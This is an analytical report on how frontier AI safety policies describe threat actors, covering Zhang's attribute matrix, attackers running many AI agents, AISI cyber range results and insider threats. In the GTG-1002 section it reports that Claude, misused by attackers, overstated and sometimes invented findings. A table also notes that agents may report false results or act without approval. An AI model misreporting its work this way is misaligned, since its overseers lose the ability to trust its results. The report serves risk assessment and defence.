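The table compares six policies. Its wording comes from Zhang's April 2026 survey and the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), except where a company has published a newer version. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since the survey, most recently in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Zhang also used a version of Google's policy that the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had replaced four days before the survey's cut-off date.

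| Developer and version | Actor for known weapons | Actor for new weapons | Actor for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | None described |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or no human at all | "Unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |
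| Google, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | The same | None in the threshold |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | A group with extensive resources | None described, but the policy uses expert teams as a benchmark |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low-skilled, medium-skilled or expert, depending on the level of risk | An expert with a doctorate | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
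| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert | An expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |

Small differences in wording can change who fits a description. A civil engineer has a basic technical background, so she fits Anthropic's description, but her background may not be "relevant" enough to make her a novice in OpenAI's sense. Google describes its actors by resources, not education, so a biochemist with no money would fit its description, but a wealthy person with no scientific training might not.

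Microsoft defines its risk levels by both the actor's skill and whether the weapon is new. A model reaches the "high" level, as quoted by METR, if it gives meaningful uplift either to an expert developing a new weapon or to a medium-skilled person developing a known one. It reaches the "critical" level if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person developing a known weapon. Microsoft thus treats help as more serious when it reaches less skilled people, presumably because there are more of them.

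OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still applying its April 2025 policy to its Astra model in August 2026. One of the policy's tests, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is whether a harm is "net new", meaning that the actor could not already cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. A nerve agent attack might be net new for a novice but not for a state that has made nerve agents for decades.

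The companies also measure uplift from different baselines, so two of them could agree about the actor and still reach different answers. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests using the best models of 2023 for its new-weapons threshold.

Several developers promise realistic testing in their policies. Microsoft, for example, says the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities should reflect the resources available to actors. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise unless the policy specifies those resources. The developers of major open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions of threat actors, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

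None of the weapons thresholds in the table assumes that the actor is an insider. Google judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with staff misuse at its current thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Its current policy does consider malicious employees, but at a later threshold, when AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that all developers at that threshold restrict and monitor everyone, including the chief executive, but it does not commit to following this recommendation alone.

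### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, covers known types of weapon. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe.

CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The actor is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses CB-2 if the team could use it to complete the whole project without such a specialist.

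A threshold is most sensitive when the assumed actor lacks only what the model can provide. A model that teaches textbook science perfectly but has no original ideas might cross CB-1, because novices lack textbook knowledge, but not CB-2, because the team's PhDs already have it. If Anthropic assumed that the CB-2 team already included a world-leading specialist, a model could no longer cross the threshold by replacing one. If Anthropic instead assumed a team without PhDs, a model would have to do both the PhDs' work and the specialist's. Either change would make CB-2 harder to cross.

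Anthropic has changed its description of this actor at least twice. In March 2025 it added a threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which need not belong to a state. In May 2026 Anthropic added the missing specialist, in a revision it says was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification. The new wording could still change the assessment of a borderline model. A model that saved an expert team several months would help it, but might be unable to replace the specialist the team lacked.

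The assumed actor also affects how strongly a company guards its weights. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For CB-2, it suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4, because a well-resourced team might steal the model or pay someone to do so.

Google reasons similarly about its weapons threshold, but its argument is weaker. It recommends a security level slightly above SL2, partly because the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from the model probably lack an OC3 group's ability to steal it. However, a crime syndicate with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell them to someone with that interest. Google's recommended level includes some measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, which reduces this risk.

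### Zhang's matrix

Zhang's taxonomy would replace phrases such as "well-resourced" with a shared set of 29 tiers across six attributes.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Prompts existing products | Runs own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters model weights | Extends what the field thinks possible |
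| Prior knowledge of the harmful field (P) | None relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out work and solves problems alone | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisation (C) | One person or a cluster of up to four | About 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional knowledge |
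| Infrastructure (I) | Publicly available | Restricted, through an institution or insider position | Purpose-built, under the actor's own control | Large-scale, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Money (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

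A profile combines one tier from each row of the matrix, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. An assessor who is unsure can give a range, such as T1 to T3 for anyone who will spend up to a month.

Even the most detailed actor in the policies, Magic's undergraduate, leaves gaps in the matrix. He has a time horizon of T4 and a budget on the border between F3 and F4, and he seems to be acting alone. Magic does not specify whether he can retrain a model or only prompt it, or whether he has privileged access to any system. Magic may have had clear answers in mind, but another company trying to repeat its test would have to guess.

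### Two profiles and two tests

Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher with the profile S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. He has graduate training in microbiology and access to a shared university laboratory. He works alone, has less than $1,000 and has been pursuing his aim for several months.

The second is a group of five criminals who want money, with the profile S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2. They have bought hacking tools and can spend at least $50,000, but they know little about their targets and want to finish within a week.

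Both actors could be described as "moderately capable", but they need different things from a model. The researcher already has much of the scientific knowledge but needs help with planning and logistics, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help trained biologists plan a long project. The testers could also supply any steps the researcher would already know. Otherwise, a model's failure on one of these steps could hide how much it would help with the rest.

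The criminals need facts about their targets and about the weaknesses of particular systems. For them, Zhang suggests testing the model's knowledge and whether the model speeds up research into a target. The test should run over several continuous sessions, because a group can share the work and return to it.

A model that answers factual questions very well but loses track of any plan longer than a page would pass the criminals' test and do badly on the researcher's. A developer that ran only the researcher's test might declare the model safe even though it was giving the criminals what they needed.

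The examples also show how easily assessors can place an actor in the wrong tier. Zhang puts the researcher at S2, for people who run their own models, but describes him as having little experience beyond consumer products, which would be S1. Testers would keep the public product's safeguards on for an S1 actor, but for S2 they would have to consider an open-weight model with the safeguards removed. The criminals are placed at I3, for actors who control their own infrastructure, but they rent theirs. This matters to anyone planning how to stop the group, because a hosting company could cut off rented servers.

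If the taxonomy's own examples are ambiguous, independent assessors may well disagree about harder cases. Zhang checked the matrix against 13 published conditions for a good classification, but the judgements were Zhang's own. Asking several assessors to classify the same actors separately would be a more demanding test.

### Intent, access and the deployment environment

The matrix leaves out intent, so two actors with the same tiers could have different aims. The researcher's ideology and the criminals' greed appear only in the accompanying descriptions.

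The matrix also counts insider access as infrastructure, so a student with a laboratory key and an engineer who can use an AI company's unfiltered model share a tier, I2. Both rank below a criminal group with its own servers, at I3, even though the engineer may have a much better model than the group could obtain. The problem is smaller for the open-weight releases Zhang had in mind, because everyone can download the same model. An assessor of a closed model needs a separate row for access.

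A Chinese scheme from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, places more emphasis on access. It divides a threat into the deployment environment (where and how the model operates), the threat source (whoever or whatever might cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do). In the blackout example, the environment might be an agent with access to a power company's network, the source might be the extremist, and the capability might be the model's skill at finding flaws in control systems.

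Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme. Assessors first identify "red lines", the outcomes they consider intolerable. They then look for combinations of environment, source and capability that could contribute to those outcomes, and treat these scenarios as "yellow lines", or early warnings. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is lower.

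*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' policies focus on what models can do and cover the deployment context less systematically. Under the Shanghai scheme, by contrast, the assessed risk can change when a developer connects an unchanged model to new tools. The AI itself can also count as a threat source, since the scheme covers risks such as self-replication.

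The scheme is less precise about people. In its summary of the biology tests, the laboratory refers only to "threat actors" and does not indicate how much training or money they have. It tested 18 models and placed none in the red zone, but could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said that a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling. Zhang's matrix could supply some of that detail, and the Shanghai scheme could supply the row for access that the matrix lacks.

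### Rules for combining attributes

A profile describes an actor but does not measure how dangerous the actor is overall. Zhang says that no single tier should decide this and gives no formula for combining the tiers. The matrix alone can rank one actor above another only if the first is at least as high in every row and higher in at least one. It cannot rank Zhang's two examples, because the researcher is higher in knowledge and time while the criminals are higher in the other four rows.

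One way to rank actors is to score each attribute and multiply the scores. This resembles multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which is correct if each chance is conditional on success at the earlier stages. But attributes tend to occur together. Suppose 10 per cent of would-be attackers have the necessary scientific skill and 10 per cent have access to a suitable laboratory. If skill and access were independent, 1 per cent would have both. People usually get into laboratories because they have scientific training, however, and if 80 per cent of those with access have the skill, 8 per cent of would-be attackers have both.

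Another approach is to treat an actor as only as capable as its weakest attribute. This works when nothing can replace what is missing, as with the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. But actors can compensate for weakness in most attributes. An actor with money can hire a hacker, rent laboratory space or buy stolen passwords. An insider's access can replace both money and skill, and a patient actor can spend time learning.

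The two rules can rank the same actors in opposite orders. For example, a drug gang and a few amateur hackers might both want to break into a power company. An assessor scores each from 1 to 5 on skill, money and access. The gang gets 1 for skill and 5 for money. It gets 3 for access because it knows an employee it could bribe. The hackers get 2 for everything.

| Rule | Gang | Hackers | Ranked higher |
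|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 15 | 8 | Gang |
| Take the lowest score | 1 | 2 | Hackers |
| Take the lowest score after the gang exchanges two points of money for two of skill | 3 | 2 | Gang |

With multiplication, the gang's money raises its score whether or not the gang can use it, while under the weakest-link rule the money has no effect. If the gang can hire a competent hacker, as the third row assumes, it scores 3 for everything.

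Even the first result depends on how the assessor numbered the levels. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, every score would fall by one. The gang's product would then be 0 × 4 × 2 = 0 and the hackers' would be 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the hackers would rank higher even though neither actor had changed. Tier numbers show only order. Nothing in Zhang's matrix implies that tier 4 is twice as dangerous as tier 2, or that a 3 for money is equivalent to a 3 for knowledge.

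An assessor can avoid these problems by working through a particular attack and asking, at each stage, whether the actor has what it needs or could get it in time. The gang's money helps only if the gang can find a suitable hacker. If the gang has $100,000 and spends it all on a hacker, it has none left to bribe the employee. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme shows how badly attempts to buy capability can go.

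If a $20 AI subscription provides advice that once required an expensive consultant, the gang gets more skill for its money and has more left for the bribe. CB-2 concerns an extreme case, in which the team needs a specialist so rare that it may fail to recruit one even with millions of dollars. A model that could replace that specialist would remove this barrier.

### Should developers share profiles?

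Zhang argues that companies can use the same attributes to describe different actors, in reply to the objection that companies have different threat models and should not have to adopt the same one. A developer of biology software has good reason to worry about different people than a developer of coding agents does. One could file a profile at P1 and the other at P4, and readers would see that the two had tested for different dangers. Without the profiles, both might report "no significant uplift" and appear to agree.

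Zhang wants developers to set out their profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests match them. Outside auditors would check both, and a public register would record the profiles before the test results were known. A company that found its model helped novices could not then claim it had been concerned only about experts.

To show what happens without a common framework, Zhang cites a 2022 study of six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance records. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in which attributes the agencies assessed accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence.

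That leaves 62 per cent with other causes, so to make their results comparable, developers would probably have to measure the attributes in the same way as well as use a common list. A shared form may even hide disagreements about anything it leaves out. If one developer fears its own engineers and another fears only strangers, both could enter I2 for privileged access, and the matrix would not show the difference.

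## Attackers who run many AI agents at once

Zhang's matrix and RAND's scale both measure an attacking group's size by counting its members. That made sense when people had to do nearly all the work of an attack. An attacker who runs AI agents can pay for computing to do some of that work, and can stop paying as soon as the job ends.

### What headcount used to measure

An assessor can infer more from a group's headcount than how much work it can do. A group that has recruited 100 skilled helpers and kept them quiet probably also has money, competent leaders and a firm purpose. Size is also a weakness, because any member may talk. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of giving the plan away in a year, independently of the others. The chance that the plan stays secret for the year is then 98 per cent with one person, 82 per cent with ten and 13 per cent with 100.

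| Cost of size | A group of people | One person running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Finding skilled people who are willing to do harm | Almost none, if the model cooperates |
| Pay | Salaries, often for months | A charge for computing while the agents run |
| Trust | Members may steal, quit or inform | Agents may report false results or act without their operator's approval |
| Secrecy | Every member knows something | The provider of a hosted model can see the work, but nobody monitors a private copy |
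| Management | Leaders divide the work and combine the results | Similar, though software can do part of it |

An attacker who uses AI agents instead of human accomplices avoids most of the cost of recruitment and some of the cost of pay. The attacker has to trust the agents to be accurate rather than loyal, and keeping the plan secret depends on whose computers run the model.

Some developers already treat scale as a danger in itself. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the expertise and availability of human operators limit attacks in which AI only assists, whereas fully autonomous systems could work on many targets at once without a break. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up such attacks, so it depends on the volume of attacks a model makes possible as well as the model's skill.

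### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that ran many instances of Claude at once against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it.

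Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

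If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work, agents let each operator do five to ten times as much. The two examples suggest a higher ratio, roughly 20 to 30 hours of AI work for each hour of human attention. Neither figure measures how many staff the group saved, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a hacker's, and the examples leave out the time people spent building the system.

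Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The operators had to spend time checking every result, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic concludes that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002's reliance on widely available hacking tools supports that view. But Anthropic also describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it had built its own software to direct the agents. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can save a capable organisation labour, but much weaker evidence that amateurs could run such an attack without an organisation behind them.

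Outsiders cannot check much of this account. *Anthropic's AI attack story*, an article on Stork.AI, objects that Anthropic published no file fingerprints, internet addresses or logs, which security companies usually provide so that others can look for the same intruder. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests, and could see only what the group did with Claude. If members did other work by hand or with other tools, AI's share of the whole campaign was lower than that.

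### Giving each agent more to spend

An attacker with money for computing can run more agents or let each one work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the second option with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the number of tokens an agent could use raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks. At the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

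As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which is 25 times as many. If the pattern continued, the next 25 percentage points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. An attacker can therefore get better results from the same model by spending more, but each further gain costs far more than the last. At some point the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, so the cost per success falls at first and then rises.

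Recent models make better use of large numbers of tokens than older ones did, and AISI later found that the newest were still improving at 100 million tokens or more. The benefit depends on the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code, and very little when feedback is missing or delayed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points on a set of difficult medical questions.

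Running many agents at once favours attacks on computers over biological ones. An agent can find out in seconds whether a stolen password works, but someone growing cells may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

### The simulated network attacks

Most of AISI's tasks test one skill at a time. Good results on such tasks can be misleading, because a real attack takes many steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors.

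AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent must complete 32 steps to take over the network, work that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a simulated industrial control system. The models' performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of computing they used, with no sign of levelling off.

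In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, the following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed the industrial control simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten runs.

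AISI has since built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both versions of OpenAI's Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

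These tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need active defenders. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond. A setup error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not depend on cloud services.

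AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not buy the same attack for $168. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

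### Fifty attempts at one target

Fifty attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), but only if the attempts are independent.

A human group might need years to make 50 attempts, while someone running agents might need a day, so the assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. Fifty copies of a model have the same weights, and so the same knowledge and gaps. Chance affects the words each copy produces, and therefore which approach it tries first, but it doesn't add techniques the model never learned. The copies usually have the same tools and instructions as well.

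Suppose a model can never break into 60 per cent of targets, however often it tries, and has a 12.5 per cent chance per attempt against the rest. Its average success rate is still 5 per cent, because 0.4 × 12.5 = 5. But for a target chosen at random, the chance of success after 50 attempts is:

0.4 × (1 − 0.875^50) = 40 per cent

| Attempts at one target | Every attempt independent | 60 per cent of targets impossible |
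|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |

A tester who ran the model once against each of many targets would measure 5 per cent in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to run the model repeatedly against the same targets and see whether the successes cluster. On Zero Energy, they clustered completely. An attacker with either version of Astra would probably have needed only one run, while more runs of GPT-5.6 Sol might have achieved nothing.

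McFadyen and colleagues provide broader evidence, though not from hacking tasks. They compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them found the answer. On a software engineering test, this only raised the average success rate from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent. The gains were also small on the other tests that involved working in a computer environment, and newer models tended to benefit less than older ones. This was partly because splitting the budget gave each run less time to make progress. But on that software test and two others, at least 92 per cent of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving similar answers, which suggests that it had no new approaches to try even with tokens left.

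An attacker can reduce the overlap between agents by using different models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a web article on open-weight models in security research, reports that two Chinese models together solved more of ten test scenarios than either did alone. The pair also had twice the token budget, so using different models may not explain the whole improvement.

Shared blind spots matter much less to an attacker who does not care which target is breached. Suppose someone makes one attempt at each of 50 unrelated companies, and the model has no chance against 60 per cent of such companies. Each attempt still has a 5 per cent chance on average, and the attempts are now independent, so the chance of at least one success returns to 92 per cent. Running many agents therefore helps a criminal who will extort anyone more than a spy who needs one particular ministry. If all 50 companies rely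 on the same software, however, the attempts are no longer independent, and the model may break into many of them or none.

### Work that more agents cannot speed up

Some steps have to wait for others. An intruder cannot search a database before getting into the network that contains it. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s, gives the limit. If a fraction s of a job must be done in sequence and n workers can share the rest equally, then:

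speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a quarter of an attack has to be done in sequence, 100 agents finish it only 3.9 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than four times as fast. Running 100 copies of the 32-step attack at once would mainly give an attacker 100 chances of success and would do little to shorten the fastest run.

Finishing a long sequence of steps also depends on reliability. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and about 98.4 per cent of the time to finish six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a slightly better model can complete tasks that a worse one cannot, even with many extra copies.

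Agents can't physically grow a virus, carry equipment or unlock a door. They can write instructions for people or place orders, but the attacker then has to find willing helpers and trust them, which agents were supposed to make unnecessary. Even with agents, Aum Shinrikyo would have needed chemicals, a factory and members who could run it safely.

Someone also has to combine the agents' results and decide which to believe. If 100 agents each reported three findings a day and a person needed ten minutes to check each finding, checking them all would take 50 hours a day. Other agents can check findings when there is a simple test, such as whether a password works, but judging whether a stolen document matters is harder to automate. Agents can also build on each other's work. RAND observed one AI model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same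 target.

A small group can afford to run many AI agents for a short time, but not to maintain the equivalent of a large agency's permanent staff. Based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median figures on Zero Energy, each agent costs about $11 an hour. At that rate, running 100 agents for a day would cost about $26,000, while running 1,000 agents continuously for a year would cost about $96 million.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end, however, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, but if they all stopped at the same obstacle, they would be worth less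 than one run that got past it.

A final limit is that many agents on a hosted model are easy to notice. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second, faster than people could have typed them. This sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group, though only after it had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Spreading the work across many accounts makes each one look less busy, but similar requests or shared payment details may connect them. One discovery can then expose all the agents, whereas an arrested member of a human cell may know only a few others.

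Open-weight models remove this limit, but they are weaker than the best closed models. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautions that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that began with Mythos Preview.

### Revising the profile of a small group

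If a group of three people with $10,000, ordinary hacking skills and a few weeks to spare can run capable agents, an assessor should change some parts of the group's profile but not others.

| Attribute | Raise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Yes, within the group's budget | Agents can do much of the work on computers |
| Knowledge of hacking | Yes, as far as tests of the same model support it | Agents can find and try out methods the group does not know |
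| Skill with AI | No | Someone has to set up the agents, direct them and judge their results |
| Time | Only for work that agents can share | The group may finish sooner, but some steps still have to wait for others |
| Money | No | The same budget buys more work, but the group is no richer |
| Equipment and materials | No | Agents cannot supply a laboratory or its contents |
| Access | No | The group needs a suitable model before it can run any agents |
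| Intent | No | More labour does not change what the group wants, though an easier attack requires less resolve |

In a biological attack, the agents would add labour only for planning, ordering and analysis, and the group would still have just three people to do the laboratory work.

The increase is also limited for hacking. At $11 an hour, $10,000 buys about 900 hours of an agent's time, which is roughly half a year's work for one person if an agent's hour is worth as much as a human's. The group could use all of those hours at once by running 100 agents for nine hours. But RAND's OC4 level assumes 100 people working for a year, or about 180,000 hours. An assessor who moved the group to OC4 because it could briefly run 100 agents would overestimate its labour by a factor of about 200, and would also credit it with legal protection and spying networks that it does not have.

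Zhang's matrix doesn't account for the labour of AI agents, because its organisation row only counts people. An assessor could leave that row at one to four members and separately record how many agent-hours the group can afford, on which model, and how many results its members can check in a day.

The same adjustment applies to rich attackers. A state that spent $10 million on agents at the same price would get about 900,000 hours of work, roughly what 500 full-time staff do in a year. It could also employ specialists to check the results and run the agents on its own computers. Agents may therefore let a small group attempt things that once needed a team, while the gap in labour between that group and a state widens.

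## Human insiders and how organisations guard against them

An insider already has access and may need little money or help to do harm with it. An attacker who lacks that access does not gain it by running more agents. Governments and companies guarded against insiders long before advanced AI existed, but they still disagree about who counts as one.

### Official definitions

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for US government agencies, defines an insider threat as one posed by someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly," their authorised access to a government resource. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also includes unwitting harm. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. That includes contractors, repair staff and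 people who left years ago.

Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now uses the term for anyone with past or present access or knowledge. It reserves "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause the organisation harm or loss, or are likely to, and uses "insider event" for the harmful or potentially harmful activity.

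Suppose an engineer at a company with 2,000 staff leaves a laptop containing secrets on a train. The company has no insiders under NPSA's old definition but at least 2,000 under the new one, one of whom has caused an insider event. CISA would describe the lost laptop as an unintentional insider threat. Two surveys of "insider incidents" could therefore produce very different totals from the same events.

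NPSA made the change because careless staff also cause losses, and because its old definition did not distinguish the people with access from the few who become dangerous. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach AI developers, points out that "literally everyone" is now an insider. Paul Martin, who once ran NPSA's predecessor, and Mercer prefer to define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

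The broad definition is better for deciding whose access to control, since an employer cannot tell in advance who will betray it, but the narrow one is better for estimating how many people are dangerous.

### Careless, coerced, recruited and planted insiders

A deliberate insider does harm knowingly, for reasons such as money, resentment or belief. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, offered his services to Soviet intelligence three years later and spied on and off until his arrest in 2001.

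Careless insiders don't intend harm. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know a rule and ignore it, from those who make a mistake, such as mistyping an email address. The threat of prison does little to prevent accidents, but training and better-designed systems can help with both negligence and mistakes.

Coerced insiders know that they are doing harm but act under threat. In 2004, a gang held hostage the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast and forced the men to help remove about £26.5 million from the vault. Nobody could have predicted this from either man's past or character.

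An outside group may also recruit an employee with money, flattery or an appeal to ideology. Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside group recruits and directs them. But *Insider Threat*, training material from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites a report in which 70 per cent of known American spies had volunteered rather than been recruited. A company that looked only for foreign recruiters would miss such people.

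A planted insider has hostile aims before joining. Ana Montes was already working for Cuban intelligence when she started at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became its senior analyst on Cuba before her arrest in 2001. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining. They warn that the best insiders may never be found, so the known cases may understate how common planting is.

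### The critical path to a hostile act

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), the psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe how an ordinary employee typically becomes a deliberate insider. It starts with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty in getting on with others or ties to people who might encourage a crime. Stress follows, perhaps from debt, divorce or a missed promotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, such as quarrelling or breaking security rules. Finally, the organisation responds badly. Managers may ignore the signs, or may humiliate or dismiss the person without considering what he might do next.

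Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, appears to fit this path. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Years earlier he had burgled sorority houses. By 2000, the anthrax vaccine programme he worked on was in trouble, and he had emailed a colleague about his paranoid thoughts and told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. His laboratory left his access in place. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists still doubt that he was guilty.

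The evidence for the model comes mainly from looking back at known offenders. In the report that DISA cites, 80 per cent of known spies had shown behaviour that raised security concerns, and 25 per cent had been through a life crisis. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common both were among loyal colleagues. Investigators also search a spy's past far more thoroughly than an innocent person's, so they find more.

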